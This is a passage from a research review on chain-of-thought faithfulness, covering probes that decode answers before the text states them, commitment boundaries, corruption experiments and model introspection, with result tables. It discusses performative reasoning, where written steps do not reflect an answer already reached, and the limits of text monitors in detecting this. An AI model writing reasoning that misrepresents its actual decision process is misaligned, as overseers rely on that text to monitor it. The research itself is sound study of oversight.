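In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 99% over the chain, while the monitor's rises from 35% to 97%. The slopes are 0.14 and 0.62 per chain, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.48. The rate would be zero if both methods improved at the same speed.

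| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the two sets of questions is very clear for R1, but for GPT-OSS the rate on the harder questions is still about half the rate on the easier ones. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, and the GPT-OSS probe was right just 51% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, so poor transfer may distort its curve. Forced answering requires no training and shows the same pattern, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain the overall result.

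The accuracy curves are more informative than the rate, which can be zero even when the text lags far behind the activations. This would happen if the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor from start to finish, because the slopes would match.

The monitor had instructions not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The gap therefore measures how late a preference appears in the text. A capable reader who was free to answer the question could probably predict most of R1's choices on MMLU-Redux without reading any of the chain. In these cases, the text omits that the model has already reached an answer, but a reader may still be able to infer what the answer is.

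The researchers repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with four smaller DeepSeek models. In larger models, the final answer was generally easier to decode early in the reasoning, though the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little. A large model can recall an answer that a small one has to work out in several steps, so performative reasoning depends on both the model and the question.

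### Why probes on single tokens failed

An ordinary linear probe, which uses the activations at one token, predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, barely above the chance rate of about 28%. The attention probe reached 88%. In its simplest form, an attention probe learns a vector *q*, gives each token so far a weight

*a*ₜ = exp(*q*·*h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q*·*h*ₛ),

and classifies the weighted sum of the activations. It can therefore rely on a few tokens and ignore the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model updates its answer at particular tokens and does not keep a copy at every later one. It has no need to, since attention can retrieve the information from wherever it is.

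This probably explains an earlier negative result. The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* tested whether single-token probes on Gemma 3 27B could predict which of two answers was correct on 500 difficult questions. The chains averaged 260 tokens, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The post concludes that the model mostly computes its answer at the end, but suggests trying probes with attention in case the information is spread over the sequence.

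An attention probe combines information from many places, including the question, so it could be computing part of the answer itself. The researchers trained another probe on random labels, which scored 28%, and took this as evidence that their probes only read out what is already there. But no probe could learn to predict answers from random labels, however much it computed, so the low score doesn't rule out that their probes compute part of the answer. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself produces the answer.

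### Backtracking and internal confidence

If all reasoning on easy questions were for show, a model would write "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" just as often when its answer was already settled as when it wasn't. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark inflection points, the steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They then selected the chains in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 chains met this criterion.

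The confident chains contained 0.020 inflection points per step, and the others contained 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence is much too strong for a roughly twofold difference. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, since harder questions lead to both lower confidence and more reconsideration.

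A closer link in time would be more convincing, so the researchers looked for one. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before the changes in confidence, and the results varied with the window length and the threshold for a large change. Individual chains can still show a clear match. On a question about Python 3, R1 at first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

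The probes also allow early exit, which ends the chain once the probe is confident enough and uses its prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a confidence threshold of 95% saved 68% of R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.

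*Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe as a filter during reinforcement learning. It reports less performative reasoning in all four domains tested, with the largest absolute drop on programming problems, from 26.7% to 7.6%. The final model's accuracy on those problems also fell, from 21.4% to 18.3%, although peak accuracy during training was higher with the filter than without it. On MMLU-Redux, only 1.6% of the reasoning counted as performative before the filter was added. Boppana and colleagues found R1 confident throughout 41% of its chains on the same benchmark, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

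None of these probe results show that an early answer affects what the model writes next. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence for a simpler choice, whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the model's decision, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering against the predicted decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. So at least some early states affect both the decision and the reasoning given for it, though at the low end of that range steering left most decisions unchanged.

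### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which the answer becomes fixed. They forced an answer after every sentence in chains of thought from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

They define the step confidence *p*ᵢ as the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after *i* sentences. With *p*₀ for no chain and *p*ₙ for the full chain, they set a threshold halfway between the two:

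τ = *p*₀ + ½ (*p*ₙ − *p*₀).

A sentence is in the no-guess stage if confidence is at or below τ. Above τ, it is in the mid-guess stage if the forced answer differs from the one the model finally gives, and in the final-guess stage if the two agree. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence:

*i*\* = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

The invented figures for forced answering in the pencil problem illustrate this. Suppose confidence is 0.30 without a chain, then rises to 0.38 after the plan, 0.60 after the multiplication, 0.97 after the subtraction, 0.98 after the check and 0.99 after the final line. The threshold is 0.645, and the subtraction is the boundary because it brings the largest rise, 0.37.

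The definition leaves unclear which answer *p*ᵢ refers to. If *p*ᵢ measures confidence in whichever answer is leading, the largest rise could be for a wrong guess that the model later drops. An appendix instead treats *p*ᵢ as the probability of the final answer's first token. That would avoid this problem, but *p*ᵢ would then reflect high confidence in a different answer only if both answers began with the same token.

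The rises are very uneven. In 3,119 chains from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Many chains go straight from no guess to the final answer. Others pass through one or more mid-guesses and are more than twice as long (about 690 tokens compared with 306 for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500). When the model solved the same problem several times, it tended to produce the same mid-guesses, which suggests the mid-guesses reflect real stages in its work on the problem.

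The boundary usually comes well before the end of the chain. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B took 43% to 68%. The researchers call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal because they barely change the forced answer. The researchers also report that model family affects the boundary's position more than difficulty does, which seems to conflict with the results from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond.

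Much of the conflict may come from how the studies selected chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised confidence by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning in exactly those cases. Difficulty could strongly affect whether a model needs a chain at all, but have much less effect on where the answer settles when it does need one. The section on task difficulty returns to this question.

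The two studies also seem to disagree about hedging, though both findings could be right. In the chains that Scalena and colleagues examined, sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the boundary. Boppana and colleagues found fewer inflection points in confident chains, but they compared whole chains and asked a monitor to mark only real changes of course, whereas "wait" can just as easily introduce a routine check.

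### Corrupting the chain before and after the boundary

The researchers tested the boundary by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME 2025. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random and moved each up or down by 1 to 5. In the "before" condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the "after" condition, they kept the full chain and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

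With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs in the "before" condition and 95% in the "after" condition. With half of them changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is uneven because the "after" condition leaves intact a prefix that was enough to produce the same answer on its own, and the "before" condition does not. This redundancy would create a gap even if the model used both parts in the same way. A fairer test would corrupt the prefix and leave the later text alone, to see whether the later text could preserve the answer. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with self-checks and found that the model followed the corrupted steps, but they had selected those checks for their low scores.

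The later text also affected the answer. When half of its numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, even though the prefix was intact. The model may have been copying a corrupted restatement of the answer, as Garcia's small models did. Even so, the researchers' claim that these steps have little to no influence on the output is too strong.

The boundary can also be identified only in hindsight, because it depends on the chain's final answer. If a late check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the last large rise would have come after the check, and the check would have counted as part of the useful reasoning. The steps after a boundary are therefore partly selected for having found no mistake. To learn whether they could have found one, researchers would have to resample many continuations from the boundary and count how often the answer changes.

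Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later steps are useless. Their method measures only the effect on a forced answer. The steps may still help to calibrate the model's confidence, support later turns of a conversation or affect behaviour under other sampling methods. They may also have served a purpose during training that cannot be seen in a single run.

### Detecting the boundary from activations

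Finding the boundary by forced answering takes a separate run for every sentence. To avoid this, the researchers trained attention probes to predict the three stages from the activations at the last token of each recent sentence. They trained the probes on MATH-500 problems and counted the boundary as detected when the probe predicted the final-guess stage twice in a row. The table gives the results on MATH-500 problems held out from training.

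| Model | Fires too early | Never fires | Fires exactly at the boundary | Median delay (share of chain) | Median tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |

The paper reports detection rates of 92% for GPT-OSS-20B and 98% for Qwen3-14B, which it describes as the share of chains where the probe fires within two steps of the boundary. That description doesn't fit the median delays, which are 9% and 19% of the chain. The rates seem to count any firing after the boundary, which would show that the probe rarely fires too early, but not that it can pinpoint the boundary. A probe that fires some time after the answer has settled can help save tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the model internally marks the transition.

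Stopping early lowers accuracy. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B was right 80% of the time with its full chains. Ending the chain at the first final-guess prediction kept 89% of that accuracy (about 71% correct) and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and only 6% of the tokens were saved. The probe did better than cutting every chain at a fixed fraction of its length, so it responds to differences between chains. But the abstract calls the effect on performance "negligible", which is true only of the more cautious settings.

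### Answers that form as the model writes

In controlled arithmetic, models often have no answer before they start to write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, with three worked examples in the prompt that showed how to solve them one equation at a time. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value, and kept every sum in the training problems out of the test problems.

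Before the chain began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B decoded the value of B in 50.5% of cases and the value of A in 17.9%. During the chain, both figures rose to at least 97%. The value of B became decodable before the value of A, each a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same order.

The low scores before the chain could have been a failure of single-token probes, as on MMLU-Redux. The researchers therefore also patched activations from one problem into another and checked whether the model then gave the first problem's answer. It often did when they patched activations in the chain, but rarely when they patched those in the problem statement. Each result depended mainly on the equation the model was writing and the last equation that stated a value it needed.

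These problems are simple and synthetic, and the prompts dictated the form of the chain. The chains contain no rechecking, so they stop at about the point where Scalena and colleagues would place the boundary. Up to that point, the results fit well with theirs, since both studies find that answers form during the chain. The results still count against any general claim that models decide first and write their reasoning afterwards.

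Another problem is that an early answer may not be settled at all. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. On 100 multi-digit addition problems, both an early version and the final one were right at least 98% of the time without a chain of thought. For ten of these problems, the early version had written a chain that ended in a wrong answer, although both versions could answer correctly without one. When Dalton gave both versions those chains, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. The sample is small, but in most of these cases the model followed the chain instead of giving the answer it could have given at the outset.

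The same experiment shows how forced answering can mislead. When Dalton cut the chains off two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, accuracy was only 17% to 22%. The interruption made the models much worse at sums they could do without any written calculation. Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two of the smaller DeepSeek models, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain. Low confidence under forced answering therefore does not prove that the model lacks the answer, and part of the sharp rise at a boundary may be recovery from an awkward interruption. Scalena and colleagues' selection rules exclude cases as extreme as Dalton's, but not milder ones.

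Dalton also blocked attention to the sentences in which the model used a carried digit. In the final version, blocking one such sentence did little more damage than blocking a random one. Also blocking the sentence before it, where the model had worked out the carry, did clearly more damage than blocking a random pair. Dalton concludes that a statement can be "individually dispensable" and still belong to a useful process, and offers this as a caution about both studies of performative and epiphenomenal steps. The objection applies to the corruption of text after the boundary, but it applies less to the early decoding results, which do not depend on removing single steps.

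### Whether a settled answer explains the importance probes

A settled answer explains well why steps after the boundary are removable. But Nikankin and colleagues had already excluded most of those steps, because they labelled only steps in the sufficient prefix and removed any that state the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, the prefix covers about 64% of the steps. Scalena and colleagues place the same model's boundary at 43% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. The datasets and tests differ, but the labelled steps seem to come mostly before the answer settles.

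Within that stretch, a measure of how settled the answer is would be low almost everywhere. It could perhaps separate early steps from late ones, as confidence begins to rise. But Nikankin and colleagues found only a low correlation between a step's relative position and their probe's predictions. An important step may also be right next to a removable one, with the final answer equally unsettled at both.

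Success with an attention probe also does not show that the same information is available at every step. Boppana and colleagues had to pool activations from the whole text so far, because most single tokens did not reveal the answer, whereas the importance probes use only the tokens of one step. How settled an answer is may be easier to read from a short stretch of text than the answer itself. The probes of Zhang and colleagues suggest this, since they use one token at the end of a chunk.

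The view would explain more if it were broadened to say that activations reflect how well the current approach is going. Zhang and colleagues found signs, well before an intermediate answer appeared, of whether it would be right. Models explore approaches that fail, and the steps of an abandoned approach are usually removable. A probe could therefore detect that an approach is failing and mark its steps as removable. That would explain some differences inside the prefix even if the model doesn't rate individual steps.

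Intermediate results could also be settled or unsettled, as B and A were in the arithmetic experiments. If a model recorded which values it had already computed, a probe could use that record to identify repeated results, which are usually removable. The record would be close to an estimate of importance, but it would cover what the model has computed so far, not what it will use later. It also wouldn't explain some cases, such as a new and correct result that the answer never needs.

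Researchers could test this by training both kinds of probe on the same steps. They would first use the activations before each step to predict the model's current answer, its confidence and the intermediate values already available. They would then compare only steps that match on all of these and belong to the same approach. If the importance probe did no better than chance on the matched steps, a record of progress would be enough to explain its performance. If it still separated important steps from removable ones, the activations would have to contain something beyond that record.

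## The case that the probes read the text or the labels

A sceptic can explain the importance probes without assuming that the model keeps a record of its own work. To predict the next word of a solution, a network has to register what each line says, whether its result is new and which quantities are still unknown. Any capable network that reads a chain will encode these facts in its activations, and a classifier trained on labelled steps can combine them into a good guess about which steps survive pruning. The classifier could do this even if the network had not judged the steps or written them itself.

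Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compare this with sentiment analysis. A classifier can use a model's hidden states to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but nobody concludes that the model examines its own representations of sentiment. They also re-ran an experiment in which Llama models learn, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input vectors of the words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better, so the labels could be predicted from the text alone.

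The labels may also reflect biases in the procedure that produced them, such as a tendency to keep long sentences. A probe could learn this bias and score well without detecting importance.

### Random labels and random deletions

Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes on random labels. These scored 50%, so memorising cannot explain an accuracy of 80% on held-out steps. But because random labels are unrelated to the steps, this control cannot show which features of the steps the real labels correlate with.

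Circularity is a more serious worry, since gradients computed inside the model helped choose the labels. The influence score adds up squared entries over all the tokens in a step, so longer steps tend to score higher. A step with four times as many equally influential tokens scores twice as high. Short sentences are therefore more likely to be labeled removable, and a probe could exploit that by estimating length. To check, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the pruning run that deleted steps in random order, without using gradients. These probes scored 80% to 83% on HARP and 75% to 80% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 scores are 2 to 6 points below those for the original labels, so the gradients may have helped a little there, but they cannot be the main source of the signal.

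The random-order result also limits how much the labels can depend on the order of deletion. If the order decided the labels of 40% of steps like a coin toss, no probe could score above 80%, because it would be right about half of those steps and at best all of the others. Most of the HARP scores are above 80%.

Both sets of labels still depend on the same two tests, sufficiency and attainability. The attainability test uses perplexity, which is averaged over the remaining tokens, so deleting a line of near-certain arithmetic tends to raise it and deleting a surprising remark tends to lower it, whatever either line contributes to the answer. A probe could probably detect how predictable a line was, but this is unlikely to explain much of the score. Thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 kept similar numbers of steps, so the test seems to decide few cases. Other labelling methods may be more fragile,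 and the section on task difficulty describes a probe whose accuracy fell after researchers relabelled its steps.

### Surface features and trained readers

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether simple properties of the text could replace the probe. They measured each step's position and length, its numbers and arithmetic symbols, and its similarity to the problem and to earlier steps. They used lists of phrases to identify filler, checking, planning, computation and recall. No single feature correlated strongly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all of them beat chance but did much worse than the probe.

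That excludes crude shortcuts, such as marking every late step as removable, but the features are too coarse to exclude subtler ones. The redundancy feature, for example, averages a step's similarity to all earlier steps. If a step exactly repeats one of 40 earlier steps and has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the others, its average is about 0.07, close to the 0.05 of a step that repeats nothing. The highest similarity to any earlier step would have been a better measure. The phrase list for computation includes "computing" but not "compute", so it misses "Compute 5x+9 at x=-2", one of the important steps in the paper's own sample. A linear regression also cannot express the rule that a calculation matters only if its result is new.

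A text model trained on the same labels, such as the fine-tuned ModernBERT, is a harder baseline to beat than these features or an untrained judge such as Gemini. Du and colleagues show how much the training matters. When they prompted Qwen3-1.7B to rate the importance of steps, it scored 0.021, about the same as random ranking (about 0.02). After fine-tuning on measured importance, the same model scored about 0.25 from the same kind of text.

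### A network with random weights

Nikankin and colleagues ran the chains through a network of the same design with random weights to test how much of the probes' performance the words and architecture alone could explain. The network's activations still differ from word to word, and its attention layers still mix in earlier words, so the activations encode the text in scrambled form. Probes on these activations beat chance but scored lower than probes on trained models.

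Part of the probes' success therefore requires no understanding of the chain. The rest depends on something that the network learned in training and that a random network lacks. That could equally be a judgement about which steps matter or the ability to read mathematics.

The wording of a step alone also can't explain the probes' performance, since they did worse without the earlier text. A sceptic has to argue that the probes detect how a step's wording relates to the problem and the lines before it.

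### Steps from the same chain

A sceptic could also explain that dependence on earlier text by a possible leak between training and test steps. A typical GPT-OSS chain on HARP supplies about 37 labelled steps, so if the 80/20 split ignored which chain each step came from, nearly every test step would have neighbours from the same chain in the training set.

Neighbouring steps probably tend to share labels, since most steps in an abandoned approach are removable. Their activations are also similar because they contain information about the same problem and much of the same earlier text. A probe could memorise that one stretch of a chain is removable and recognise a test step from that stretch.

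Besides distorting the headline accuracy, this leak would favour probes given the earlier text over probes given a step alone, so it could account for part of the gap between them. It would also persist if the probes used a different network's activations, since any model's activations can identify the problem and the stretch. Assigning random labels to whole stretches of a chain could reveal the leak. If every run of ten consecutive steps shared one randomly chosen label, a probe could beat 50% only by recognising neighbouring steps.

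The scores also leave out the unlabelled steps, about 25 of the 62 in the average GPT-OSS prefix on HARP. If a probe were right about 80% of the labelled steps and guessed on the others, its accuracy over the whole prefix would be about 68%. The random-order labels partly address this criticism. That procedure has no first stage, so presumably every step it deleted counted as removable and no middle group was left out. The probes still scored 75% to 83% on these labels.

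Reporting the best of 30 training epochs matters less, at least on the larger dataset. By the paper's averages, the GPT-OSS test set on HARP contains more than 10,000 steps, so the standard error is about a third of a point. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, only 121 chains remain, which yield roughly 550 test steps and a standard error of about 1.7 points. Picking the best epoch there could add a point or two.

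### Another model's activations

If a model judged its steps using information that only it had, its own activations should predict the labels best. Nikankin and colleagues ran each model's chains through the other models and trained probes on those models' activations to predict the original model's labels. For every pair of models, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the original model's own activations, and the two probes made the same prediction for most steps.

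They conclude that importance is "a more universal concept" than a property of one model. The result shows that the signal is robust, since it appears in readers from three model families, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. But it counts against interpreting the signal as private self-knowledge, because a reader has no plans for a chain that another model is writing. At most, it can predict what the writer will do next.

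A further experiment suggests that the models store the signal in different forms. The researchers learned a linear map from one model's second-to-last layer to another's, then applied the second model's probe to the converted activations. Accuracy was 65% to 70% between DeepSeek models, but only 50% to 55% when they converted other models' activations for the GPT-OSS probe. The map reproduced activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, but the researchers note that it may still have lost the directions the probe relies on. The test chains also seem to come from the model whose activations were converted. If so, the GPT-OSS probe was tested on text in another model's style, where a probe tuned to GPT-OSS's clipped sentences should be less accurate than one that detected importance itself.

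Equal accuracy across models does not quite prove that the model that wrote the steps has no private information, because models may mostly need the same steps. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a related task in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

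The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew from earlier to later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves its own stored knowledge, while capable models represent a mathematical question in much the same way.

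A comparable test for step importance would take a single chain and determine, for each of two models, which steps it can do without. A small model may need a product written out that a larger one can compute without writing it down. Researchers could then compare the probes on the steps that only one model needs. The importance studies use mathematical problems, so the results of Ashuach and colleagues give some reason to expect no private advantage. However, predicting success from a question is a different task from predicting the use of a step halfway through a solution.

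### Chains as collections of fragments

A probe could also succeed by recognising useful pieces of text, without representing a step's place in the argument. This would be plausible if models themselves used finished chains mainly as collections of pieces. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested whether models do this by having one model write a chain and giving it to an answering model, sometimes the same one. They left the chain intact or shuffled its sentences, its individual words, or blocks of *n* consecutive words. Shuffling blocks preserves word order only within each block.

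They ran eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, labelled A to H. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of them. MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are multiple-choice, while MATH-Hard requires open-ended answers.

| Pairing and questions | No chain | Words shuffled | Three-word blocks shuffled | Sentences shuffled | Full chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
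| D, MMLU-Pro | 49.9 | 69.6 | 78.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| D, MATH-Hard | 11.8 | 36.8 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| H, MMLU-Pro | 28.0 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| H, MedQA | 50.1 | 64.9 | 79.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| H, MATH-Hard | 7.3 | 28.3 | 43.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 |

Shuffling the sentences hardly matters, even in mathematics. Shuffling every word does a lot of damage, but still leaves the model much better off than with no chain. To express how much short blocks restore, Wang and Wei define

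GR(*n*) = [Acc(*n*) − Acc(words shuffled)] / [Acc(sentences shuffled) − Acc(words shuffled)],

where Acc is accuracy. For pairing D on MMLU-Pro, three-word blocks recover 8.7 of 13.9 points, or 63%. In most settings, two or three words are enough to recover half of the gap. Mathematics sometimes needs blocks of five, presumably because an equation has to keep its numbers and operators together.

Several controls address simpler explanations. Removing the sentences that declare an answer changed accuracy by about half a point or less on the multiple-choice questions. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The models also don't tolerate all scrambled text equally well. When the question itself was shuffled, the blocks had to be much longer for the models to still be able to use it.

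These findings bear on the importance labels because the sufficiency test also makes a model answer from part of a finished chain. A step may be labelled important mainly because it contains a result, such as "16 times 25 is 400", that the model needs and that appears nowhere else in the text. A probe that detected new and useful results would then predict the labels well.

The case is weaker than the table makes it look. Shuffled sentences still contain every finished result, and a reader who has all the results hardly needs them in order. Wang and Wei report a control for multiple-choice questions that removed only declarations of the answer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues removed any step from which the model could answer directly. A shuffled solution from MATH-Hard may still contain the last calculation and its result. The experiment also starts with a complete chain. A model that is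 still writing has to produce each result before it can use it, and order could matter a great deal at that stage.

### Whether a model can explain itself better than others can

Evidence of self-knowledge must show that a model has some advantage over an outside observer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model's self-reports should describe its state more accurately than another model could from the same prompt and output. In one experiment, models judge whether a sentence was generated at a low or high sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The paper compares a model's judgements of its own sentences with its judgements of other models' sentences.

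*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence for such an advantage. The researchers ran interpretability experiments on a target model and trained language models, called explainers, to predict the outcomes in words. In one task, they replaced some of the target's activations while it completed a factual sentence, and the explainer had to predict how the completion changed. In another, the target answered a multiple-choice question with an added line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

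The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the target. An exact match requires both the right verdict on whether the output changed and the right new answer. The F1 score, out of 100, measures only the verdict.

| Explainer | Activations: exact match | Activations: F1 | Hint: exact match | Hint: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
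| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

On the hint task, which resembles deleting a reasoning step, the model that explains itself has a large advantage. But it may not need to know how it used the hint. The trained explainer starts as a copy of the target, so it can work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with the hinted option, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's answers from examples. Singh and colleagues make the same point about an earlier experiment, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. They accept that simulating oneself is a kind of privileged access, but argue that it does not require the model to represent its own internal states.

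The advantage also extends to closely related models. In a third task, the explainers described what individual directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent. A judge model scored Llama-3.1-8B's explanations of itself 76.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for the older Llama-3-8B, 77.1 for the instruction-tuned version and 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other work that found no benefit from being the same model beyond what such similarity predicts. Its own interpretation is that models have special access to the abstractions they have learned, but that these results do not demonstrate awareness of their own processing.

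Other comparisons found no advantage for models predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model did itself. The hint experiment used nearly the same models, but the prompts here came from ordinary conversations, where a single forward pass cannot easily reproduce the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to predict whether answers were right, and found that a predictor's general strength mattered more than whether it had written the answers. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

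### Asking a model which of its steps mattered

No published study appears to have asked reasoning models which of their own steps mattered and checked the answers against measured importance, with another model as a comparison. Du and colleagues came closest, unintentionally, because the untrained Qwen3-1.7B that rated steps at chance level had also written the chains.

The researchers asked the judge for each step's importance in two ways. The judge either rated the step directly, from −1 to 1, or estimated the chance of reaching the chain's final answer before and after the step, and the researchers took the difference. Qwen3-1.7B scored at chance with both methods. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had not written the chains, scored 0.065 with direct ratings, about three times as high, but it was also at chance with the second method.

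The model that wrote the chains therefore had no advantage over a stronger model that had not written them. But it was also the smallest judge, so it may have failed to understand the chains or the task. It had also written the chains without extended reasoning, then judged them with extended reasoning and a different prompt. A fairer test would compare it with an unrelated model of equal ability on the same chains with the same instructions.

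A model that fails to report how important its steps are might still encode that information. In the hint experiment, the researchers chose the examples so that about half of the answers changed. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, and training greatly improved its replies. But training a model to report on its steps would bring back the sceptic's objection, because the model might learn to judge importance from the text, as any reader could. Answering that objection would require training two models of similar ability on the same labels for the same chains, then comparing them on the steps that only one of them needs.

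## Task difficulty and the limits of steering

A model may be able to ignore a written step on an easy problem but have to follow a similar step on a hard one. Renee Jia and Di Mu tested this on arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026). They then used probes to look for the difference in the model's activations, with some success. They also tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, but this almost entirely failed, even though Zhao and colleagues had made a similar method work.

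### Letting the model continue from an error

Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions, not to reason at length. They started with questions it answered correctly in at least three steps. They then corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Unlike forced answering, this method gives the model a chance to recover from the error. It also removes the later copies of correct results that complicate ordinary corruption tests.

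In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The corrupted step has her buy 7 apples and end up with 12. If the model then says she has 8, the outcome is a silent bypass. If it objects that the problem says 3, not 7, the outcome is self-correction. If it continues with 12 and gets the answer wrong, the outcome is error propagation. The table gives the percentages for Gemma and two models that the researchers tested later.

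| Model and questions | Accuracy before corruption | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma, BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
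| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

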